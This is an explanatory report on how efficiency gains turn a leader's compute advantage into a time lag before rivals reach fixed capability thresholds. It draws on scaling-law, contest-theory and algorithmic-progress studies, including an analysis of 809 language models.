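# Fixed capability thresholds and relative compute leads in AI competition

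## What it means to lead in compute, and what a fixed capability threshold is

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. A company or country with more compute than its rivals can generally build better models, and it can stay ahead as long as it keeps that advantage, even as its rivals improve. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. Meanwhile, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

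Suppose, for simplicity, that a follower (a rival with less compute and weaker models) has a tenth of the leader's compute, that neither budget changes, and that the compute needed for any given ability falls tenfold each year. The follower can then do each year what the leader could do the year before, so it stays one year behind. The compute ratio R, the leader's compute divided by the follower's, stays at 10. The tenfold rate is a convenient figure within a wide range. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

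How much that year matters depends on the ability. If customers pay only for the best model on the market, the follower has gained little. If the ability is breaking into computer networks, the owners of those networks now have a second actor to worry about, and a better model elsewhere may or may not help them.

### Training, inference and why more compute helps

Today's leading models are neural networks, which store what they learn in a very large number of adjustable numerical values called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer feeds the network text, images or other data, and software adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. The main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Training compute is the total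 amount of calculation used in training. Inference is the use of a finished model, such as asking it to plan a trip, and inference compute is the calculation this requires.

More training compute lets a developer build a larger network and show it more data. Researchers have found that as compute rises, a model's error in predicting its data falls predictably along a power law. They call these relationships scaling laws. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate from one well-known scaling law that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. Scaling laws predict overall error better than they predict any particular skill. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that performance on an individual task can improve suddenly and unexpectedly.

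Extra inference compute lets a model work through more intermediate steps before it answers, so it can solve harder problems. It also lets an actor run more copies of the model at once. An actor that can run a thousand copies has a large advantage over one that can run only ten copies of the same model.

Compute is easier to count than the other inputs to AI. Chips are physical goods, and two actors can't use the same chip capacity at once, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost. These properties explain much of compute's appeal as a yardstick, but it is an imperfect one. Pilz and colleagues caution that large training runs also take skilled researchers and that hardware alone does not guarantee a powerful model. Some significant models also need relatively little hardware. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, took about a hundredth of the training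 compute of a model like GPT-4.

### Why the same ability gets cheaper

An efficiency gain is a fall in the compute or money that a given ability requires. It has two main sources. Better chips provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Pilz and colleagues write this as a chain. An investment of *i* dollars buys a budget of *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, and that budget yields a performance of *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Performance therefore depends on money as follows:

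*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, and the gains multiply. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or about 1.4-fold a year. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms cut the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, by a factor of about 2.5 a year, halving it about every nine months. Together, these rates imply that the cost of training a classifier to that accuracy should fall about 3.6-fold a year. The recorded cost fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year.

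Efficiency gains have an access effect, which lets more actors reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which raises the performance that any actor, including the leader, can get from a given budget.

Performance here means a technical score, such as error on test data. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. Capabilities are harder to quantify, and they may appear abruptly while the score improves smoothly.

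### Relative and absolute measures

A relative measure compares actors with one another. Examples are the compute ratio and rank on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models). An absolute measure shows whether a single model can do a given task to the required standard.

Fogelson and colleagues give an everyday example of each. A government contract may go to whichever model performs best, in which case even a tiny lead wins the whole contract. Beating a human at chess, however, takes only a fixed level of skill. Any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion, and the existence of much stronger chess programs makes no difference to the champion. In a tournament between chess programs, relative skill would matter again.

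The same capability can therefore look different to two users. In another of their examples, one software engineer checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each interval. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the most expensive model's advantage shrinks as cheaper ones approach that ceiling. A second engineer wants the agent to complete longer and longer tasks at a tolerable error rate. Task length has no obvious ceiling, so she keeps benefiting from larger models.

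This example bears on a disagreement about whether compute leads last. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that diminishing returns to compute will bring models with limited budgets close to the best ones. Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three, later showed that this conclusion depends on how the gap is measured. If the measure has a ceiling, the gap eventually closes even if the leader's spending grows exponentially and the follower's stays flat, as long as efficiency gains keep raising what the follower's money buys. If it has no ceiling, the gap can last forever. Even with a ceiling, the gap may take a long time to close, because the leader can pull further ahead before the follower starts to catch up.

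A capability threshold is a fixed level of ability at which a model can do something that matters in itself, whatever rivals can do. It is the extreme case of a measure with a ceiling, because once a model is over the line there is nothing further to gain on that measure. Three thresholds come up most often in discussions of AI competition:

- A model becomes economically useful when it can do routine office work or programming well enough for firms to rely on it.
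- A model reaches the threshold for cyber offence when it can find flaws in software and exploit them with little expert help.
- Automated AI research begins when AI systems can do the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human help, which could speed up the development of the next models.

Pilz and colleagues note that most fixed capability thresholds are gradual, with ability rising quickly over a range of compute rather than jumping at one point. Hacking ability is also partly relative. A model either can or cannot exploit a given flaw, but better models and more compute may keep increasing the number of targets an attacker can hit, the speed of the attack and its chance of success against an alert defender.

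### How a follower gets access

A follower can reach a capability by training its own model. The compute ratio then matters directly, because the follower has to either find more money or wait until efficiency gains bring the cost within its budget.

It can also use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a model that stays on the developer's servers. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics chip.

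Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The follower needs the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so the method can work even on a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models by adapting an existing model with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Because distillation requires a teacher that already exists, it mainly helps those behind catch up and does not directly advance the best capabilities available.

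The remaining route is to steal the finished model by copying its weights from the leader's computers. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try.

Paying to use a model through its developer's online service is a weaker form of access because the developer can monitor customers and cut them off.

The route a follower takes affects the lag, which is the time between the leader crossing a threshold and the follower crossing it. If the follower uses open or stolen weights, somebody else has already done the training, and the lag can be much shorter than one would expect from the compute ratio. The follower must still run the model. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, whereas a popular service needs thousands. A shortage of compute may therefore do more to limit how widely a follower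 can use a capability than to stop it from getting the capability.

### Why the distinction matters

The most extreme relative lead is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. No particular compute ratio makes a lead decisive. An actor with far more compute than its followers might still lack this advantage if they can already do enough to protect themselves, while a modest lead might be enough if only the leader has crossed the threshold for a capability that followers cannot counter.

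People who want to preserve a lead can tolerate a follower's progress as long as the gap remains. Whether the gap is enough depends largely on why they wanted the lead. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) discusses the Chinese start-up 01.AI, whose founder put the training cost of its Yi-Lightning model at $3 million, compared with an estimated $80 million to $100 million for GPT-4. In a ranking based on users' ratings, Yi-Lightning tied with the original GPT-4o but placed behind the newest GPT-4. That result could satisfy a US official who aimed to keep Chinese firms in second place, but not one who used export controls on chips to deny them a GPT-4-level model altogether.

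People who worry about proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to many actors, focus on the fixed capability threshold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that restricting compute substantially limits what rogue actors can do. Efficiency gains weaken such restrictions over time. *The Closing Window* describes the limiting case, in which a single consumer graphics chip would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governments could no longer control such training by controlling compute.

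The leader's advantage can itself provide protection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects actors with more compute to stay ahead and use their better models to develop countermeasures, which would make any given level of capability less dangerous by the time others reach it. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the interval before others catch up a "critical period" and urge governments and leading companies to use it to prepare defences. How well this works depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much defensive effort or ability it takes to offset a given amount of offensive ability. A better model might find and repair a software flaw before a weaker one can exploit it, but might help much less against a toxic agent with no prospect of a cure.

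Some people defend proliferation because if only a few firms or states can afford the best models, they may be able to dictate the terms on which everyone else uses them. Followers who cross the same capability thresholds reduce that power. Both supporters and opponents of proliferation therefore need to know when a follower's crossing of a threshold matters more than the leader's remaining advantage.

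## How efficiency gains turn a compute ratio into a delay

Pilz and colleagues adapted their model of falling training costs from an earlier model of data efficiency. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) examined what would happen if machine learning needed less data. They concluded that this would help newcomers (the access effect) but would also improve the results of companies with plenty of data (the performance effect), so companies with little data would not necessarily catch up.

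### The model and its assumptions

Tucker and colleagues model a system's performance as a function *f*(*d*) of the quantity of data *d* it trains on. More data always helps, but beyond some point each extra amount helps less. An efficiency gain might work like giving everyone an extra quantity of data *c*, so performance becomes *f*(*d* + *c*). This could describe transfer learning, in which a system first learns from a different, more plentiful dataset. Alternatively, a gain might make each piece of data more valuable, so performance becomes *f*(*a* × *d*), with *a* greater than 1.

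Whether a gain adds to resources or multiplies them affects who benefits most. If a leader has 100 units of data and a follower has 10, adding 100 units to each gives them 200 and 110, and the leader's advantage falls from 10:1 to less than 2:1. Multiplying both amounts by ten gives them 1,000 and 100, and the ratio stays the same. Fogelson and colleagues treat better algorithms as a multiplier on compute, which is why a compute ratio can stay the same through any number of shared efficiency gains.

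Pilz and colleagues apply the idea to three actors. A large compute investor spends heavily to build the world's best models. A secondary actor, such as a company that puts AI tools into its products, spends a significant amount but doesn't try to lead. A compute-limited actor might be an individual or a small academic group. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a fixed level.

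At time 0 nobody can afford to train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it at time 1, the secondary actor at time 2 and the individual at time 3, although none of them has increased its budget. In Heim and Pilz's version, the large investor has already reached a more dangerous Capability Y by the time the secondary actor reaches X.

The example rests on three assumptions:

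- Each actor's spending on compute stays constant.
- All actors benefit equally from efficiency gains.
- Each actor can use only the models it has trained itself.

### Calculating the lag

Pilz and colleagues present their curves as conceptual and don't put dates on them. A short calculation can illustrate how long the delay could be, but it isn't a forecast.

Let the compute needed for a threshold fall at a continuous rate *g*, and let both actors' budgets grow at a rate *h*. Because the budgets grow at the same rate, the compute ratio R never changes. On the day the leader crosses the threshold, its budget exactly equals the compute required, and the follower has 1/R of what it needs. From then on, the requirement falls at rate *g* while the follower's budget grows at rate *h*, so the follower closes its shortfall at the combined rate *g* + *h*. It crosses after a time *T* that satisfies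 *e*^((*g* + *h*)*T*) = R. Taking logarithms gives the lag:

*T* = ln(R) / (*g* + *h*)

Suppose R is 10, the compute requirement falls to a third each year, and both budgets triple each year. Then *g* and *h* are both ln(3), or about 1.10, and the lag is 2.30 / 2.20, or about 1.05 years (12.6 months).

In units of compute, the same example starts with a threshold that requires 900 units, a leader with 100 and a follower with 10. The leader has ten times as much compute as the follower throughout. A year later, the threshold requires 300 units and the leader has 300, so the leader crosses, while the follower has 30. After another year, the threshold requires 100 units and the follower has 90, which is almost enough. The follower crosses about two and a half weeks later.

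The table below gives the lag in months for other ratios and rates of efficiency gain, with both budgets still tripling each year. The outer columns match the lowest and highest estimates of efficiency gains in *The Closing Window*.

| Compute ratio R | Requirement falls 3x a year | Falls 10x a year | Falls 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 25.2 | 16.2 | 10.6 |

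Faster efficiency gains shorten the lag even though R stays the same. If the leader has ten times the follower's compute, the follower lags by more than a year at the slowest rate and about five months at the fastest.

The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio R, so going from ten times the follower's compute to a hundred times only doubles it. If efficiency and budgets both improve threefold a year, the follower's effective compute grows ninefold a year relative to a fixed threshold. The leader would then need a compute ratio nine times as large to extend the lag by one year. Extending the lag this way is expensive, and it becomes more expensive as efficiency gains speed up.

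The formula doesn't include the threshold's difficulty, because a harder threshold delays both actors equally as long as the rates stay constant. The leader's surplus grows during the lag, and by the time the follower has just enough compute to cross the threshold, the leader has ten times the required amount.

### Relaxing the assumptions

In practice, budgets have grown unequally. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of the growth among the largest spenders. When the leader's budget grows faster than the follower's, R rises. The lag for any given threshold, however, depends only on R when the leader crosses it and on how quickly the follower's position improves afterwards.

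In one example, a follower's budget never grows, the leader's triples each year, and the compute needed to reach a given threshold falls to a third each year. If R is 10 when the leader crosses a threshold, the follower crosses it 25 months later. If the leader crosses a harder threshold the next year, R is 30 by then and the follower needs 37 months. The follower falls further behind the best models but still reaches every threshold the leader has crossed. Fogelson and colleagues likewise conclude that restricting a rival's compute delays it from reaching a fixed level of ability but doesn't stop it permanently.

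Efficiency gains can also be unequal. Leading companies can afford large research teams, which often find better algorithms first, and these companies have become more secretive about their methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon also develop their own AI chips, which may give them cheaper compute than their customers can get.

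A secret method that made each unit of the leader's compute three times as productive would turn a ratio of 10 into an effective ratio of 30. At the rates in the main example, the lag would grow from 12.6 months to 18.6. The follower would recover those six months if it learned the method, perhaps by hiring one of the leader's employees or discovering the method independently. A leader whose models sped up its research could keep finding such methods.

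Even a published method can favour the leader. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that much algorithmic progress is scale-dependent, meaning it brings larger gains to developers with more compute. The effective ratio would then grow even if everyone used the same algorithms and R stayed fixed. Followers would still catch up eventually on any measure with a ceiling, but the delay could be much longer than the simple formula gives.

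The third assumption, that actors use only their own models, matters most when developers release weights. The calculated lag is then only an upper limit, because the follower crosses the threshold when its own training run succeeds or when the weights are released, whichever comes first. If the leader released its weights after three months, the follower would have the capability by then whether the compute ratio was 10 or 1,000. Theft of the weights has the same effect.

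A follower can also learn from the leader's research without obtaining its model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this in a model of two rival countries. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining capability gap each month. Gan chooses values under which the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. With these values, about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

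Gan then considers an agreement under which both countries stop improving their models but continue to add compute, so the capability gap stays fixed. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it resumed after two years of accumulating chips, it would take only 5.7 months. Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative. The example still shows that a constant capability gap, like a constant compute ratio, can amount to a shorter and shorter delay.

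### Two kinds of payoff

The value of crossing the threshold second depends on what the actors gain from their models. If a capability is worth nothing until a model can do the job and a fixed amount from then on, the follower in the main example receives nothing for 12.6 months after the leader crosses. It then receives the full amount, even though the leader's model is more capable.

Driverless cars have such a threshold. Tucker and colleagues point out that they become a mass-market product only once they perform well enough. The first company to reach that point may have the market to itself, so an efficiency gain can initially make an industry more concentrated if it allows only one or two firms to reach the threshold. Later gains allow the other firms to reach it too.

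The same capability can also benefit some companies more than others. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system that increases users' engagement by 5%. It brings more revenue to a company with many users than to a smaller company with an identical system.

In a contest, by contrast, an actor gains only by doing well against an opponent. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading, lawsuits and competition for an audience's attention. Economists often describe contests with a formula from Gordon Tullock, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes as follows:

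*p*₁ / *p*₂ = (*C*₁ / *C*₂)^*m*

Here *p* is each side's chance of winning, or its share of a divisible prize. *C* is the effort or resources each side commits, and *m* determines how strongly the result depends on *C*. If *C* is proportional to compute and *m* is 1, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has a *p* of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

Further progress doesn't improve the follower's chances. In the main example, the follower begins with 10 of the two actors' combined 110 units of compute. Two years later it has 90 of 990, which is still 9%. The size of the increase doesn't matter, because multiplying both sides' efforts by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions*. Fogelson and colleagues compare the formula, which researchers also use to rate game players, to a lottery in which each player holds tickets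 in proportion to its strength. The follower has one ticket out of 11, and its chances stay the same if everyone gets nine times as many.

The same follower can therefore do well on one payoff and poorly on the other. In the example, its threshold payoff rises from zero to the full value over two years and two and a half weeks, while its share of the contest stays at 9%.

The 9% figure, like the 12.6-month lag, is an illustration. The follower would get 24% if *m* were one half and only 1% if *m* were 2. As *m* increases without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches certainty. The right value depends on the contest. In several board games, researchers have found that playing strength rises as a power of training compute, and the exponent affects how much a tenfold advantage is worth.

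Hirshleifer also considers contests that depend on the difference between the two sides' resources. If compute itself counts as strength, the leader's margin grows from 90 units to 810 over two years, and the follower's share falls towards zero. But Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that general capability rises with the logarithm of compute. In that case, a constant ratio of compute produces a constant difference in capability, so the follower's share stays constant. Whether a stable ratio means a stable balance of power therefore depends on how compute translates into strength.

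Hirshleifer suggests that the ratio formula suits combat under idealised conditions, such as an open battlefield and full information. The difference formula fits better when the weaker side has places of refuge or the stronger side tires and has imperfect information. A side that commits nothing loses everything under the ratio formula but can keep part of the prize under the difference formula, 6.7% in one of his numerical examples. A weak follower may gain more from being able to hide or avoid a direct confrontation than from a modest improvement in its models.

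### The number of copies

Once the follower has crossed a threshold, both actors have a model that can do the job, but the leader can use its model on a larger scale. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's inference compute and each copy needs the same amount, the leader might run 10,000 copies while the follower runs 1,000. For work that divides easily into separate tasks, the follower then needs ten months to do what the leader does in one.

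This disadvantage matters less when a single success is enough. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. An actor that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one that makes 1,000 is almost certain to. So if the follower can make 1,000 attempts and the leader 10,000, the leader's extra attempts add almost nothing to its chance of success.

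Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that fails repeatedly at a hard problem may keep failing for the same reason. Fogelson and colleagues still describe a similar pattern on benchmarks, where more attempts raise the success rate over a substantial range before returns diminish.

The threshold can also be a number of copies. A government might need 5,000 copies to process a country's tax returns on time and have no use for more. Assume that each year the compute needed to run a copy falls by two-thirds and the follower's inference budget triples. By the same lag formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's inference compute can run 5,000 copies 12.6 months after the leader can. The follower's disadvantage lasts only if the payoff keeps growing with the number of copies or depends on having more of them than an opponent.

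A follower with a narrow aim can also be more formidable than the overall compute ratio suggests. Gan points out that serving customers, improving models and doing safety research all draw on the same chips. If a leader with 100 units of compute devotes 5% of it to defending computer networks, and a follower with 10 units devotes everything to attacking them, the follower has twice as much compute in that contest. The leader could move more chips into defence, but it would have to take them from its customers or its research.

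The leader may still benefit from running more copies of its models after they have lost most of their lead in quality. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large compute investors near a performance ceiling could run more or faster copies of their models for defence. A defender that has to check every program on a network could benefit from thousands of extra copies, even if an attacker needs only a few to find one weakness.

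### Four questions for judging a case

Whether a follower's crossing of a threshold matters more than the leader's remaining advantage depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does the payoff depend on the follower's own level of ability or on the difference between it and the leader? A payoff that depends on the follower's own level still requires the right threshold, and a small difference in accuracy can be important. Tucker and colleagues calculate that raising a system's success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the average number of tasks it completes before its first error from 99 to 999. A follower at 99% may be good enough to draft letters that a person will check, but far below the threshold for a job that requires hundreds of steps without a mistake.

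2. Can the leader's better system cancel the effect of the follower's? Besides the offence-defence balance, the outcome depends on how many people adopt the defence. Pilz and colleagues note that some defensive systems might need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human oversight. If the owners of those networks refuse, the leader's better model won't protect them.

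3. Can the leader do something irreversible within the lag? It might use the time to win customers who would find it costly to leave. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office software, which could keep users there even if a competitor's model performed equally well. The relevant comparison is between the lag and the time such a step takes. If signing up most of a market takes two years regardless of how good the model is, a lag of 12.6 months is too short and faster efficiency gains make it shorter still. If the step takes three months, the follower may arrive too late.

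4. Does the follower have enough inference compute to use the capability? A criminal group looking for one vulnerable company may need only a few copies of a model. A country that wants AI to do much of its office work needs enough copies to do the work of millions of people, and if it has a tenth of the compute required, most of that work will still need human staff.

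## What it costs to reach a given capability: measurements across 809 models

How long a follower has to wait depends on how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied this using records of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The three MIT researchers wanted to know whether leading developers owe their results to scale, to techniques shared across the field, or to private methods. They found that compute explains most of the progress of the best models, while better techniques have made it possible to reach older levels of performance with far less compute.

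### How the study separates compute from technique

The researchers recorded each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and adjusted it for lucky guesses. They estimated training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. They then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result:

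log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100%. This scale accounts for the ceiling on test scores. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% only to 95%.

The other terms capture different kinds of technique:

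- The period effect measures progress shared by all developers. The study divides its two and a half years into three periods and compares models of equal compute across them.
- The developer effect measures a lasting advantage that one company has over others, such as better data, better engineering or a stronger teacher model to learn from.
- The remainder covers everything particular to a single model, including specialised training and luck.

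Dividing an effect by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of compute. The last period's effect is 0.69, which is 0.87 powers of ten, or a factor of 7.5. A developer in early 2023 therefore needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to get the same score.

Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft used its compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, but DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within a single company, some models used compute about 40 times as efficiently as others.

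### Why compute dominates at the frontier but not at a fixed score

The study makes two comparisons. One follows the best model available, from Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last. The other follows the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The contributions in the table are in log-odds and don't add up exactly because of rounding.

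| | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | Up about 5,000-fold | Down about 50-fold |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Contribution of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Contribution of developer's methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Contribution of model-specific factors | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

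At the frontier, growth in compute was enough to account for the entire improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and they summarise these figures as 80–90%.

Shared progress contributed 0.7 in both comparisons. That is small next to the effect of a 5,000-fold increase in compute, but it matters a great deal to a developer that only wants to match an old score. A new technique can help the leader and the follower equally even when most of the leader's progress comes from its spending.

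Not every developer could achieve the 50-fold reduction. Shared progress accounted for a factor of 7.5, and Nvidia's advantage over Google for roughly another factor of ten. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and only the shared techniques would have fallen just short of the leader's early-2023 performance by late 2024. With Nvidia's methods as well, it would have had more compute than it needed.

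When the researchers included small developers, the compute needed to reach 15% fell about 8,000-fold. This is weaker evidence than the 50-fold figure because they didn't publish the analysis behind it, and because it depends on the single smallest qualifying model, which makes it sensitive to errors in the data.

### How far the results can be stretched

A score of 15% is 15% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Models had already passed that level by January 2023. The result shows that the compute needed to reach a modest ability fell greatly, but it doesn't establish that the compute needed for hacking or AI research will fall at the same rate.

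MMLU-Pro is also only one test. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the researchers found an 11-fold gain from shared progress, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro, and compute still accounted for about three quarters of performance at the frontier. Both analyses leave out reasoning models, which rely heavily on extra inference compute, because the researchers lacked data on how much of it these models use. When the researchers added ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale. Reasoning models have become much more important since the data ended in March 2025.

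Some of the compute figures are doubtful because companies such as OpenAI don't publish theirs, so the study relies on outside estimates for large proprietary models. If GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of the estimated amount, compute would still account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 points gained at the frontier under the same calculation. The researchers repeated their analysis without these estimates and again found that compute contributed most. But the published breakdown for that check contains an error, since its four contributions add up to 1.2 and the stated total is 2.5.

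The formula also seems to overstate compute for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The study's estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁴ for a later version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. DeepSeek may therefore have been considerably more efficient than the study's estimate implies.

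The study covers models that companies chose to build and release, so it can't show what would have happened if a company had trained the same model with ten times the compute or with a competitor's methods.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

The 7.5-fold gain averages about 3.5x a year between the midpoints of the first and last periods, but all of it came between the first period and the second.

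Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated 3x a year, which is at the low end of the other estimates. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, and studied only pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. So their estimate leaves out gains from later stages, such as training a model to reason or follow instructions.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and a different group of colleagues, combines many tests into one capability scale and estimates 6x a year. They measured how much capability rose with compute within families of similar models, then attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms. The first step relied on just 12 of Meta's Llama models. As a check, they also measured directly how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability had fallen. The median was about 10x a year,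 but individual results ranged from 2x to 400x, and they considered the method "quite unreliable".

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours strict limits on AI development, and uses much the same direct method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a series of capability levels and, at each one, draws a line through the models that successively set the record for least training compute. The median slope was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x. The author's best guess was 20x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x.

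MIRI's estimate is meant to measure catch-up, or how much compute others need to reproduce a capability once somebody has achieved it. It therefore includes distillation and data generated by stronger models, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to exclude from its main estimate. Including them makes sense when calculating a follower's lag, as long as the follower can get the leader's outputs. MIRI's estimate is much less useful for judging how quickly the leader can improve without more compute.

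Critics of the MIRI estimate argued that developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the tests, and that the results vary too widely to trust. At one capability level, the slope was about 30,000x a year. When the author reran the analysis without two models that a critic singled out, the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x.

Another objection is that reasoning models save training compute by using more inference compute. In one of the author's own examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But it used so many more tokens per question that it cost more to run. A follower short of inference compute would gain less from this kind of progress than the training figures imply.

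In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho has since moved his estimate towards the middle of the range, to about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the rate lies between 2x and 50x. He also accepts the researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism of his earlier statistical model, which assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given time. Correcting this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower. The large developer effects in the MIT study suggest that the assumption was wrong.

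With fixed budgets and a compute ratio of 10, the lag is the time the requirement takes to fall tenfold:

| Fall in compute requirement | Basis | Lag for R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | Ho and colleagues (2024), pre-training only | 25 months |
| 6x a year | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 15 months |
| 10x a year | Ho's current best guess | 12 months |
| 16x a year | MIRI, median | 10 months |
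| 60x a year | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months |

Ho's 80% range alone spans 7 to 40 months. A government that expects two years to prepare for a dangerous capability could have only 7 months.

However, budgets are unlikely to stay fixed. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that developers respond to efficiency gains by investing more, because each dollar buys a better product. A follower that invested more would shorten its lag.

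### Gains that appear only at large scale

The lags in the table may be underestimates for a small follower, because much algorithmic progress appears to depend on scale and so favours the leader.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides well-known techniques into those that help at any scale and those that need a lot of compute to show their full benefit. It measures each by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. The biggest gains generally came from techniques that needed scale. The paper classes the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as compute-dependent and estimates its gain from published results at 20x to 50x. Layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a stable range, gave a gain of about 1.7x at any scale.

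Their own experiments support this only weakly. They tested several techniques on models with 50 million and 110 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Two supposedly compute-dependent techniques made the smaller model much less efficient (0.52x and 0.67x) and the larger one only slightly less efficient (0.96x and 0.93x). The combined gain from three techniques that should have worked equally well at both sizes fell from 3.5x in the smaller model to 1.8x in the larger one.

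*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides stronger evidence (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most improved compute efficiency by less than 2x. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient error target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one.

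Extending these trends to the largest training runs of 2023, they calculated a total gain of 3,360x since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, two changes whose benefits grow with compute. For a very small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over roughly the same period might be only 20x, less than the 32x they would expect from better hardware over ten years.

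A follower's lag depends on how quickly the compute requirement falls at the follower's own scale. If the requirement falls threefold a year for the leader but only twofold for a follower with a tenth of the compute, the lag is about 40 months instead of 25. The leader may also be first to find techniques that save more compute at larger scales, since they can look unpromising in small experiments.

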